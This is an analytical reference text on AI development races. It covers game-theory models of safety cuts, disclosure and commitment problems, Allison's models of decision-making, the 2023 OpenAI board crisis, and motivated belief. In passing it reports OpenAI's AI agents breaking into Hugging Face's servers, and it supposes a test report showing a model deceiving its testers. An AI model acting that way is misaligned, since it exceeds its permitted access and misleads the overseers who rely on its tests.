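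Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. With two teams, when nobody knows any capability, even their own, both choose a safety level of µ/(2e), capped at 1, which is full safety. Each expects to win half the time, and lowering its safety would risk disaster in races it would have won anyway. When each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses c/(1 + e), again capped at 1. A weak team now knows that it will probably lose, so it gives up little by lowering its safety to improve its chances.

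When both capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, and its safety level is the gap between the teams divided by e. Suppose e is 1 and the gap is 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing a level just below 0.2 and still have some chance of a working AI. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its level to 0.3, where the follower would have to give up all its safety just to draw level.

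The table gives the chance of disaster for two particular pairs of teams and the average over all possible pairs. The figures are this reference's calculations from the paper's formulas.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair: 1.2 and 0.9 (µ = 1.5, e = 1) | 25% | 40% | 70% |
| Distant pair: 1.4 and 0.3 (µ = 1.5, e = 1) | 25% | 30% | 0% |
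| Average, µ = 1.5, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Average, µ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Average, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in all three averages, which is the paper's main result. But AI companies can test one another's released models, so they are far from ignorant. The more useful comparison for them is between private and public capabilities, shown in the last two columns, and which is safer depends on the conditions. When skill matters a lot and enmity is high, the average risk of disaster is much higher with public capabilities (23%) than with private ones (8%). This is because a disaster under secrecy requires a weak winner, which happens only when every team is weak, while a disaster under publicity requires only that the two best teams be close, which happens more often. When skill matters less and enmity is lower, public capabilities are safer (42%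 against 56%), because a modest lead is enough to deter the follower. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest more sharing in the friendly case and more secrecy in the hostile one, though they add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

Every team in this model already knows exactly how much risk each cut in safety adds, so the result is not an argument against researching how dangerous AI is or publishing that research.

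### When disclosure calms a race

In the table, publicity raised the risk for the close pair and removed it for the distant one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, ask which effect is larger. They think the earlier model exaggerates the danger of publicity by assuming that the team with the best score always wins. In their version, the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to, and a number they call decisiveness, m, sets how much more likely. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

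Suppose two states learn that they are exactly level. If decisiveness (m) is 20, a state that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about five percentage points, so both will keep cutting safety. If m is 2, the same cut gains half a point and is hardly worth the risk. As m falls, states that know they are level quickly become more careful. States that don't know each other's position change their behaviour much less, because their rival might be well ahead or well behind. Public information is therefore riskier than private information only when small leads decide the race and enmity is high. In the paper's main illustration, the switch comes at m = 6.

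Nobody has measured m for AI. It would be high if the first company to automate its own research gained a permanent lead, and low if followers could copy each advance within months. It may also change over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, and that American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing work on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the American and British governments could see how their efforts would produce a weapon, so funding and secrecy increased. If AI follows the same course, a disclosure that would have slowed the race early on could speed it up near the end.

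Their other historical cases are suggestive but mixed. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was narrowly behind. President Eisenhower, who had not treated the American satellite as urgent, made it a priority, and the country had one in orbit four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, however, secrecy led the US Air Force to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviet Union had 4, against 40 of their own. The paper suggests that the American build-up might not have happened had the facts been public. Yet the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after it had learned the true count, so the earlier mistake does not explain those.

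The effect of a wide gap can depend on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a state that is behind and could use a new technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state waits until it has caught up. Between bitter enemies, however, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, because the state that is behind would rather risk using the unsafe technology than lose. A disclosure showing that an American company is far ahead of a Chinese one could therefore reassure the American company and alarm Beijing.

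### Learning what a rival intends

Knowing a rival's plans is most useful in a stag hunt, but each side must know the other's. Suppose the company head learns that her rival also puts the danger at 20% and would gladly hold back if she did. If the rival doesn't know that she feels the same, it may race out of fear, and if she suspects this, she will race too. They need *common knowledge*: each knows that both prefer restraint, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

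Firms also need to be able to see a rival's change of plan in time. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model of gradual development, each firm sees its rival's work only after a delay, when the rival deploys it. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before anybody notices. At low levels of danger the delay makes no difference, because the firms would race even if they could watch each other constantly. At high levels they can keep to a safe pace however long the delay is. In between, they can do so only if the delay is short enough. Greater danger lengthens the delay they can tolerate, so convincing evidence of danger can make up for some secrecy. With a constant risk and the profit and safety rates from one of the paper's examples, raising the risk by about 30% triples the longest tolerable delay (again this reference's calculation).

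More visibility does not always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, distinguish transparency, meaning how fast a firm sees that its rival has stopped, from trust, meaning how confident it is that the rival is rational and not the kind of firm that never stops. Stopping is permanent in this model, so each firm would like its rival to stop first. With little trust, both race until disaster strikes. With a middling amount, both may stop immediately or both may race to the end, and here a small improvement in transparency can do harm. It reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof, so a firm that would have stopped immediately now waits for its rival to stop first. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when a stop becomes visible very quickly. A limited measure, such as a quarterly report on each company's training runs, could improve transparency enough to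 encourage waiting but not enough to make immediate stopping stable.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

A distinction from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) helps to sort these cases. War is costly, so two rational states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute land worth 100, the stronger has a 70% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. The stronger expects 60 from a war and the weaker expects 20, so any division that gives the stronger between 60 and 80 leaves both better off. Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational states might fight anyway.

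One reason states fight is that they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. The stronger state may be able to win nine times in ten, and so refuse to accept less than 80. It can say so, but it would say the same if it were bluffing, so its rival may not believe it and may offer too little. Better intelligence about the stronger state's chances of winning could prevent a war that starts this way.

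States may also fight because they cannot bind themselves to a bargain. Suppose the weaker state will soon have a weapon that raises its chance of winning from 30% to 80%. It offers to keep the present division forever, but both sides know that it will do better by demanding more once it has the weapon, and no court can hold it to its word. The stronger state may therefore attack now, while its expected payoff from war is still 60, even though neither side is mistaken about anything.

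An AI race can have the same structure. At a 5% danger, the two-player example from the threshold calculation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing against a restrained rival yields 0.50. The two company heads could share all their data, agree on the 5%, know each other's plans and finances perfectly, and both want to exchange promises to hold back. Each would still see that the other would gain 0.50 by breaking the promise, and their perfect knowledge would only make this clearer. If they could watch each other and punish a breach, the promises might hold, because the punishment would change what each stood to gain.

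If the danger is 20%, the two leaders are in a stag hunt, and a sincere promise is enough because neither gains by breaking it. But if safety research later reduced the danger to 5%, the same promise would need to be enforced, and two well-informed leaders would foresee this when they made it.

A winner could offer to share the prize, which would make losing less frightening. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems too. This seems right for control of the most powerful AI, which might look impossible to divide. A company or country could promise its rivals a share of the benefits, but once it had won, there might be no way to make it keep that promise. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's distinction to states racing towards superintelligence and likewise treats commitment as the larger problem. Amodei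 appeared to agree in January 2026, when he said that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" to slow down.

Fearon has since written about AI, though without using his old distinction. His chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. It would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would depend on thousands of steps going right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and the enemy could add decoys, hide weapons or smuggle them into cities. North Korea's nuclear weapons still protect it from invasion, even though its economy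 is tiny compared with its adversaries'. Fearon concludes that the fear of a rival reaching AGI first does not justify an all-out race or a pre-emptive attack.

If Fearon is right, leaders who expect AGI to bring military dominance overestimate the value of winning, and correcting that mistake could ease the commitment problem. In the two-player example, cutting the stakes of winning and losing from 1 to 0.4 brings the threshold below 5%, so neither side would want to break its promise. But the argument concerns war between nuclear-armed states, and is little help to a company estimating the profits it would lose by coming second. Fearon also says that he has no considered view on the danger from AI systems that act on their own. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, so Fearon's argument can reassure only those who accept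 it.

### The number of firms

The more competitors a company has, the more plans its head has to know and the more promises she has to trust. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competition adds danger even without this complication. In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, the firms put more of it into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

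The policies they examine change these incentives. Mergers reduce the number of firms. A cautious public project can offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care. Limits on computing power and other resources are less reliable. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when few firms compete they can also make it safer, because the firms spend some of them on precautions. According to an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down as well. This contradicts Anthropic's argument in June 2026 that a pause by one company would only change who leads, although the effect depends on rivals believing the commitment.

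The finding about the number of players is uncertain, because one of the three economists, Mattias Polborn, had reached nearly the opposite result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, every player deploys its own version of the technology, and the least careful player sets the risk for everybody. Two players are the worst case. A small gain in strength raises a player's chance of winning only about two thirds as much with five equal players as with two, so there is less to gain from recklessness. In the model of Armstrong and his colleagues, more teams add danger when capabilities are public, but can reduce it when capabilities are private and skill matters most. An analyst should therefore ask how AI goes wrong before recommending mergers. Polborn also finds that the player who most wants to win determines how much restraint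 is possible, so assurances from the others are of little use without one from that player.

### Questions to ask about a disclosure

Before a company or government publishes something about its AI, or a funder pays for a tool that would reveal it, an analyst can ask:

1. Does it reveal danger, capability or plans? A single test report may show both that a model deceives its testers and that it is far ahead of its rivals. If so, can the company publish the evidence of danger without the evidence of its lead?
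2. What do rivals believe now? News that an opponent is weaker than they feared may calm them, as it might have done in the missile gap. News that it is stronger may do what Sputnik did.
3. Will the competitors turn out to be close? If they will, and small leads decide the race, expect them to speed up. If they are far apart, expect calm, unless the one behind would accept almost any risk to avoid losing.
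4. Would a leader who was sure of her rival's restraint still gain by racing? If she would, learning the rival's plans will not stop her.
5. If she would not, how soon would she notice the rival breaking its word? The disclosure helps if it shows a breach before the rival can build a lasting lead. If it merely makes waiting for the other side to stop first more comfortable, it may delay both.
6. Does it cover the competitor who most wants to win? The others may have to match whatever that competitor does, however much they know about one another.

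## Finding out who decides and what each person stands to gain

The calculations so far treat each company or country as if it were one person. But the head of a company usually needs other people's agreement to delay a training run, and some of them can reverse her decision or replace her. A forecast may therefore change nothing if only she believes it, and may still matter if she ignores it but her board believes it.

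Political scientists studied this problem in governments long before AI companies existed. The best-known work is Graham Allison's on the Cuban Missile Crisis. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) explains the same American decision in three different ways. Allison turned the paper into a journal article in 1969 and a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

### Three explanations of one blockade

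In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, the ExCom, who spent most of a week comparing responses. He then chose a naval blockade over bombing the sites. He put the chance of disaster at between one in three and even, so he knew the danger when he chose.

Allison's *rational actor* model treats the government as one person who compares the options and picks the best. Doing nothing would have let the Soviet Union double its missile capability and made American warnings look empty. Diplomacy would have taken too long to stop the missiles becoming ready. The Air Force could not promise that a small air strike would destroy them all, and a strike of 500 sorties would have killed many Russians and invited retaliation against Berlin or Turkey. A blockade was firmer than doing nothing,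 left the next move to the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, and kept any clash at sea near Cuba, where the United States was stronger. If this explanation is right, information could have mattered a great deal, unless the blockade would have remained the best choice whatever the advisers learned. For example, an assurance that a small strike would work might have led the government to choose bombing.

The *organisational process* model starts from the fact that a president acts through large organisations, which mostly do what they have already prepared to do. The Air Force's doubts about a small strike came from such routines. Its planners classed the missiles as mobile, so they could not assume the missiles would still be where the plane had photographed them, and they worked from an existing plan for a much larger attack. When civilian analysts looked again the following week, they thought a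 small strike could well succeed. Kennedy had therefore rejected the strike partly because of an estimate that nobody around him had checked. Better information could have corrected the estimate, but only if somebody had asked how the planners had reached it, and it could not have given him an option that no organisation had trained to carry out.

Correcting that one estimate might also have made things worse. Kennedy's advisers did not know that the Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons. If they had learned only that a small strike would work, they might have attacked an enemy who could have answered with those weapons.

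Allison's third model, *governmental politics*, is the main source of what political scientists call *bureaucratic politics*, the view that an organisation's decisions result from bargaining among people with different posts, interests and power. Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting such missiles in Cuba, and congressional elections were three weeks away, so doing nothing would have badly damaged him politically. The generals wanted an air strike. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, argued for a blockade, as did two of the people Kennedy trusted most, his brother Robert and his aide Theodore Sorensen. In Allison's account, Kennedy gave as much weight to who supported the strike as to their arguments.

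On this view, information changes a decision only if it reaches somebody who can use it in the bargaining. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected since August that the Soviet Union was sending missiles. He was right, but few of his colleagues agreed, and he spent much of September on his honeymoon in France. His suspicion had little effect until there were photographs. An ally in the discussions might have helped him more than a better forecast.

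### What the critics leave standing

An early critique, Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), argues that a president has more power than the other bargainers because he appoints the heads of departments, chooses whom he listens to and can dismiss anyone who disagrees too much. Robert Kennedy was in the ExCom because the president wanted him there, not because he was attorney general. When a Soviet missile shot down an American plane over Cuba on 27 October, the ExCom decided to bomb the base responsible, and the president overruled it. Krasner also thinks the theory is dangerous because it gives leaders an excuse. If "the machine" made a decision, voters cannot sensibly punish the president for it. Company heads use a similar excuse when they say that their investors leave them no choice.

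Krasner concedes that officials sometimes settle a matter themselves, but only when the president is not paying attention. The air strike estimate is a counterexample, because it misled Kennedy even though he was giving the crisis all his attention and could overrule anybody in the room. Krasner's objection is therefore stronger against the governmental politics model than against the organisational process model. How far it applies to an AI company depends on who can dismiss whom, because a board can dismiss a chief executive, whereas a secretary of defence cannot dismiss the president.

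Twenty years later, Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, criticised the logic of all three models. They found it hard to tell what each model assumes, and argued that many of Allison's conclusions do not follow from his assumptions and that several claims in the organisational process model are wrong. They proposed sorting explanations by how many people decide, whether those people want the same things, whether they are fully rational, and whether they have full information. Sorted this way, Allison's second and third models overlap heavily, and his rational actor model assumes full information.

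An analyst who assumes that the decision-maker knows everything can't tell an information constraint from an incentive problem. The four questions also help identify an easily missed case, in which many people want the same thing but fail because each of them sees only part of the situation. Suppose the company head, her safety staff and her board would all delay the training run if they knew that the latest tests had failed. The engineer who saw the tests fail assumes that somebody has told them, but nobody has. The company looks divided, but telling them about the failed tests would change the decision without changing anyone's rewards.

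The third criticism is of the best-known saying in this literature, that where you stand depends on where you sit. In a 1992 article in *International Security*, the political scientist David Welch argued that a person's post is a poor guide to the position they take. Hoyt (2000) lists Welch's article among the main critiques of the approach, along with Bendor and Hammond's and a 1994 study by Edward Rhodes. Rhodes studied the US Navy, where aviators, submariners and surface officers compete for money, and found that an admiral's own branch did not explain what the Navy bought under him.

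The missile crisis supports Welch. The generals wanted to use force, as one would expect from their posts, but McNamara, who ran their department, did not. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, favoured a strike although he held no post. Krasner adds that in 1966 and 1967 the secretary of defence argued for diplomacy in Vietnam while the secretary of state defended the military.

Even so, the people who knew how the Air Force had made its estimate knew because of where they worked, and only someone in the ExCom could argue with the president about it. A person's job is a fairly good guide to what they see, what they can do and what they could lose, but the analyst has to find out separately what they want.

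### How to map a decision

An analyst can use what survives of Allison's work without accepting his models as theories:

1. Write down the decision and its alternatives, with a date. "Start the run on Monday or wait two months" is specific enough, but "take safety seriously" is not.
2. List everyone who can start, delay or veto it. Add those who could undo it afterwards by resigning, suing, withdrawing money or dismissing whoever made it.
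3. For each person, write down what they know, who told them and what that person had to gain by telling them.
4. Write down what each person would gain or lose under each alternative: equity, funding, promotion, reputation, dismissal. Dates matter, because somebody whose shares vest in March may act differently in April.
5. Work out whose agreement is necessary. A person with no formal vote may still be essential.
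6. Ask of each essential person whether they would change their mind if they knew more, and then whether they would if they had less to lose.

The last step can give a different answer for each person. A director may lack information, while the investor who could overrule her has it but has no reason to care. Informing the director is then not enough.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He had his job back by the following Wednesday. This is the clearest case so far of an AI company's legal decision-makers being unable to make a decision last.

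OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a profit-making company. The board had a duty to the non-profit's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and no separate duty to investors. Four of its six members voted to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Greg Brockman, the chairman, lost that position and resigned from the company the same day.

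| | What they could do | What they knew | What they could gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The four directors** | Dismiss the chief executive | Their own dealings with Altman and evidence that Sutskever had collected | Their reputations and the mission. The outside directors held no equity, but Sutskever did |
| **Altman** | Rally staff and investors, or start again elsewhere | What he had told the board, and how loyal the staff were | His post and reputation. He held no direct equity |
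| **Employees** | Leave together | Almost nothing about the board's reasons | Their jobs and a planned sale of their shares |
| **Microsoft** | Hire the staff | Learned of the dismissal just before the public did | An investment of about $13 billion, and products that relied on OpenAI's models |
| **Other investors** | Cancel the share purchase | Little more than the employees | The value of their stakes |

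The planned sale would have let employees sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. For many, it was a chance to turn paper wealth into cash, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt.

Microsoft had no seat on the board and could not veto its decisions. But late on Sunday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group, and the company made clear that other OpenAI staff could follow. Employees could now threaten to leave without risking unemployment. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter saying that they might go to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. If they had gone, the directors would have run an almost empty company while their former staff built the same technology for Microsoft, which had no duty to OpenAI's mission.

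The board gave in. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left it, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Altman regained his board seat the following March, Silicon UK reported.

More information might have kept some employees from signing. They had very little, and the directors gave them no examples of what Altman had done, even when staff pressed them. But two of those who signed knew a good deal. Sutskever had put together the case against Altman, and he later testified that much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. More facts about Altman would not have been enough to stop Sutskever, at least, from signing. He had the same post and the same evidence on Monday as on Friday, but by Monday the company seemed likely to fall apart.

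Everybody else's motives are harder to identify. Money, loyalty to Altman, pressure from colleagues and anger at an unexplained decision all pushed employees in the same direction, so we cannot tell from the number of signatures which mattered most. An analyst could learn more by comparing people who had shares to sell with new employees who had none. Employees probably did not need Microsoft's offer, because other technology companies were also offering jobs.

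The directors also lacked information, in their case about how people would react. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. If the board had filled in a table like the one above beforehand, it might have prepared its evidence, talked to Microsoft or waited until the share sale was over. But Toner said in 2024 that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. So if they had been warned about the staff's reaction, they might have decided not to act at all, because the warning would not have given them a way to succeed.

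The episode is weaker evidence about decisions on dangerous AI than people often suppose. A law firm that reviewed it for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But the episode changed what people at OpenAI could expect if they opposed the chief executive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that he was already worried about its culture before the episode, and that the removal of three safety-focused directors more or less settled the matter for him. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI.

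### Careers and money in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Researchers who had resigned over safety at other companies, mostly Google, left after years of work and presumably with vested shares. Coxon's statement is better evidence of what he believes because resigning cost him money. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but he criticised that company just as sharply.

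Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what pressure to race would do later, and about what he sometimes felt was "excessive paranoia" over OpenAI and China. Outsiders can therefore learn more from his resignation about the incentives inside Anthropic than about any particular decision there.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Axios quotes him putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and writing that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But Hubinger stayed at the company when Coxon left. Since they had the same employer and similar views of the risk, neither can explain why they chose differently. Hubinger thinks Anthropic is trying its best, and he may also expect to do more good inside. When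 people like Coxon leave, the public learns something, but the company loses someone who might have objected to the next training run.

Employees who object may risk their jobs as well as their shares. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that by 2 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both sides. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says the company told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in after its AI agents broke into the servers of another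 company, Hugging Face. He says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, and the researchers' letter says he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not described what the researchers shared, and a company can have good reasons both for punishing a leak and for not publishing its contents. A company that could not trust its staff with secrets might also stop letting outside evaluators in. But the effect on the remaining staff depends on what they believe happened. If a researcher thinks that a frank conversation with METR could get her fired, she will say less, and her incentive constraint will become an information constraint for METR, the board and any official who relies on METR. An AI reasoning tool that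 summarises staff reports cannot remove that constraint, because the reports will leave out what staff were afraid to write down.

The sums in Anthropic's November securities filing are much larger. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within 12 months. The total is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion per quarter. Anthropic can meet it only if it keeps growing quickly, renegotiates or raises much more money.

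Anthropic may still be able to afford to wait two months. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice what falls due in the next year. If the commitments are fixed, Anthropic owes the money whether or not it trains a new model, so waiting costs only the revenue it loses by having an older model to sell, less what it earns by using the spare computers to serve customers. That may be modest for a few weeks, but over several years of slow development, Anthropic would lose customers to competitors while still having to pay for its commitments. The commitments therefore give it much more reason to avoid a long slowdown than a short one.

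Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes the October version of the filing, which warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the company may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are. But buyers are used to skimming long lists of risks, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger. So an investor who buys the shares may have accepted the risk or may not have taken the warning seriously.

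Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also sets out who could stop a training run. It describes a trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, that can elect and remove a majority of the directors. On matters that go to shareholders generally, a company controlled by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes through a share with no economic value. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic in August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so his stake is a poor guide to his power. Mowshowitz reads the rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On this reading, Anthropic's staff would have a formal role in defeating their board, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat theirs. The trustees may have the least to gain from racing, but an analyst who looked only at the trust would miss the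 people who can overrule it.

### When the chief executive knows enough

Suppose the company head is convinced that she should wait two months for her safety staff's tests. As in the earlier example, winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9. Each company's AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. The tests would cut her AI's risk to 8%, but waiting would lower her chance of winning from 50% to 48%. Her expected payoff is −0.84 if she waits and −0.90 if she starts now, so she should wait.

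But her board can replace her. Suppose her successor would start the run immediately and get rid of the safety staff, raising the risk of the company's AI to 12%. The expected payoff is then −1.00, worse than if she had never ordered the delay. Ordering it is the better choice only if she thinks there is more than a 62.5% chance that the order will stand, and this is before she gives any weight to her own career. If losing her job costs her another 0.1, the figure rises to about 77%. (These figures are this reference's own calculations.)

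Better evidence still helps her in some cases. If she learned that the tests would cut the risk to 5%, and gave no weight to keeping her job, she should order the delay if there was more than about a 33% chance that the board would let it stand. If she is sure that the board will overrule her, no finding about the tests can change her choice. The same finding might matter more to the directors, because it could make them more likely to support her. But she may be unable to convince them of it if it rests on confidential test results or on her trust in one engineer's judgement.

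Even when nobody can overrule a leader, their orders may not be carried out. Allison writes that Kennedy had ordered the withdrawal of American missiles from Turkey before the missile crisis. They were still there in October 1962, when the Soviet Union could bargain for their removal. Historians have since questioned how firm the order was. If it was a real order, Kennedy's government had not carried it out, even though he knew what he wanted and had the authority to demand it.

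The company head's reasoning also has a weakness, because her belief that somebody worse would take over if she resisted could be a motivated one. It lets her keep both her job and her good opinion of herself. She may still be right, and Altman's return shows that staff and investors can defeat even a board. An analyst should ask which directors she has consulted, what they said, and whether she has tested how much delay they would accept.

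## Telling honest error from self-serving belief

The company head believes that a worse successor would replace her if she ordered a delay. Asking whether she really believes this would reveal little. She could lie, and even if she didn't, someone with a motivated belief answers as sincerely as someone who has made an honest mistake. Her answer also would not show whether she got her job because she was already an optimist about AI, since people who think AI is too dangerous to build are unlikely to run AI companies.

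### What each explanation predicts

What decision-makers do is often better evidence than what they say. Someone who takes a dangerous risk may have made an honest error, may know the danger and accept it, or may hold a motivated belief. These explanations predict different behaviour:

| | In private | After bad news | When seeking advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest error** | Acts on the belief they state in public | Changes their mind as readily as after good news | Asks whoever knows most, including critics |
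| **Knowing risk-taking** | Protects themselves, for example by selling shares | Carries on, and may hide the news | Asks well-informed people, but confidentially |
| **Motivated belief** | Acts on the belief they state in public | Finds reasons to discount it, or avoids looking | Asks people who are likely to agree |

Private behaviour can reveal that someone knows the danger, but it cannot distinguish honest error from motivated belief. To tell these apart, an analyst has to see how the person handles evidence.

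Suppose the company head puts the risk from her next model at 5% and would stop at 10%. The model then fails a test that dangerous models fail three times as often as safe ones. If she is honest, her estimate rises to about 14% and she stops. If she gives bad news only half its proper weight (the square root of the likelihood ratio), her estimate rises to 8% and she carries on. If the model then passes an equally informative test, the two results cancel out and an honest leader's estimate returns to 5%. A leader who halves the bad news but accepts the good news in full ends up at 3%. After four such pairs of results she is below 1%, although her estimate should still be 5% (these figures are this report's own calculations). More testing has made her more confident that the model is safe, so a funder who paid for the tests would have made things worse.

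Experiments have found this kind of lopsided learning. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, reviews two in which researchers repeatedly gave people accurate information about how their IQ ranked against others'. Participants adjusted their estimates too little after bad news and came closer to the correct adjustment after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the researchers assigned ranks at random, so participants could reason correctly when the answer did not reflect on them. In another experiment, researchers made people buyers or sellers and paid them for accurately predicting a future price. Their predictions still depended on which price would benefit them.

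Professionals show this bias too. Mutual fund managers trade more boldly after a good year but do not become correspondingly cautious after a bad one. These findings show that intelligence and a reward for accuracy are not enough to remove the bias, though they do not show how strong it is in someone deciding whether to train an AI model.

### Bankers' own houses

The 2008 financial crisis offers the best-developed tests outside the laboratory. Banks had turned millions of mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, and when house prices fell, many of the securities lost most of their value. If the people who created and traded these securities knew a crash was coming, better forecasts would have been useless to them.

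Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied what securitisation managers did with their own homes. A banker may sell a bad mortgage for the bonus, but has no such reason to overpay for a house. They took names from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, and traced 400 mid-level managers through public property records. They compared these managers with 400 analysts who covered large companies outside homebuilding, and with 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property, matched to the managers by age and place of work.

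Managers who foresaw the crash should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying more. But in each of those years the managers sold only 2 to 4 homes per 100 homeowners, fewer than the analysts did. In 2005 they bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones 12 times per 100 homeowners, against 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap with the analysts but could explain the gap with the lawyers. The managers were also bolder in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than in New York, though the Californian comparison with analysts is based on only 52 people. Between 2000 and 2010 the managers' homes returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' did.

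Bonuses could explain some of the buying. The managers' average recorded income was 37% higher in 2004–2006 than in 2000–2003, and people with more money buy bigger houses. But if the managers had known that the boom would end, they should have treated the extra income as temporary and spent cautiously. Instead, the average home they bought cost 3.4 times their income during the boom, up from 3.2 times before it. Cheng and his co-authors also checked whether the managers had shifted the risk to their lenders. The managers had borrowed about the same share of the price as the others, and were no more eager to buy in states where a lender cannot pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets.

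Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise of the study "somewhat flimsy", and pointed to the mansion of the founder of Magnetar, a hedge fund that had bet against mortgage securities. People want to live in nice houses even when they expect prices to fall. This is a good reason not to infer much from one person's purchase, but a weaker objection to a comparison between groups, because analysts and lawyers like nice houses too, and the managers still bought more. Magnetar's founder could also afford to lose money on a house because he expected to make far more from the crash. Cheng and colleagues admit that they could not see whether any managers had made similar bets. They add that the managers were not subprime borrowers themselves, so their home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of the riskiest loans. Some managers may have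 known that the loans were bad without expecting prices to fall across the country.

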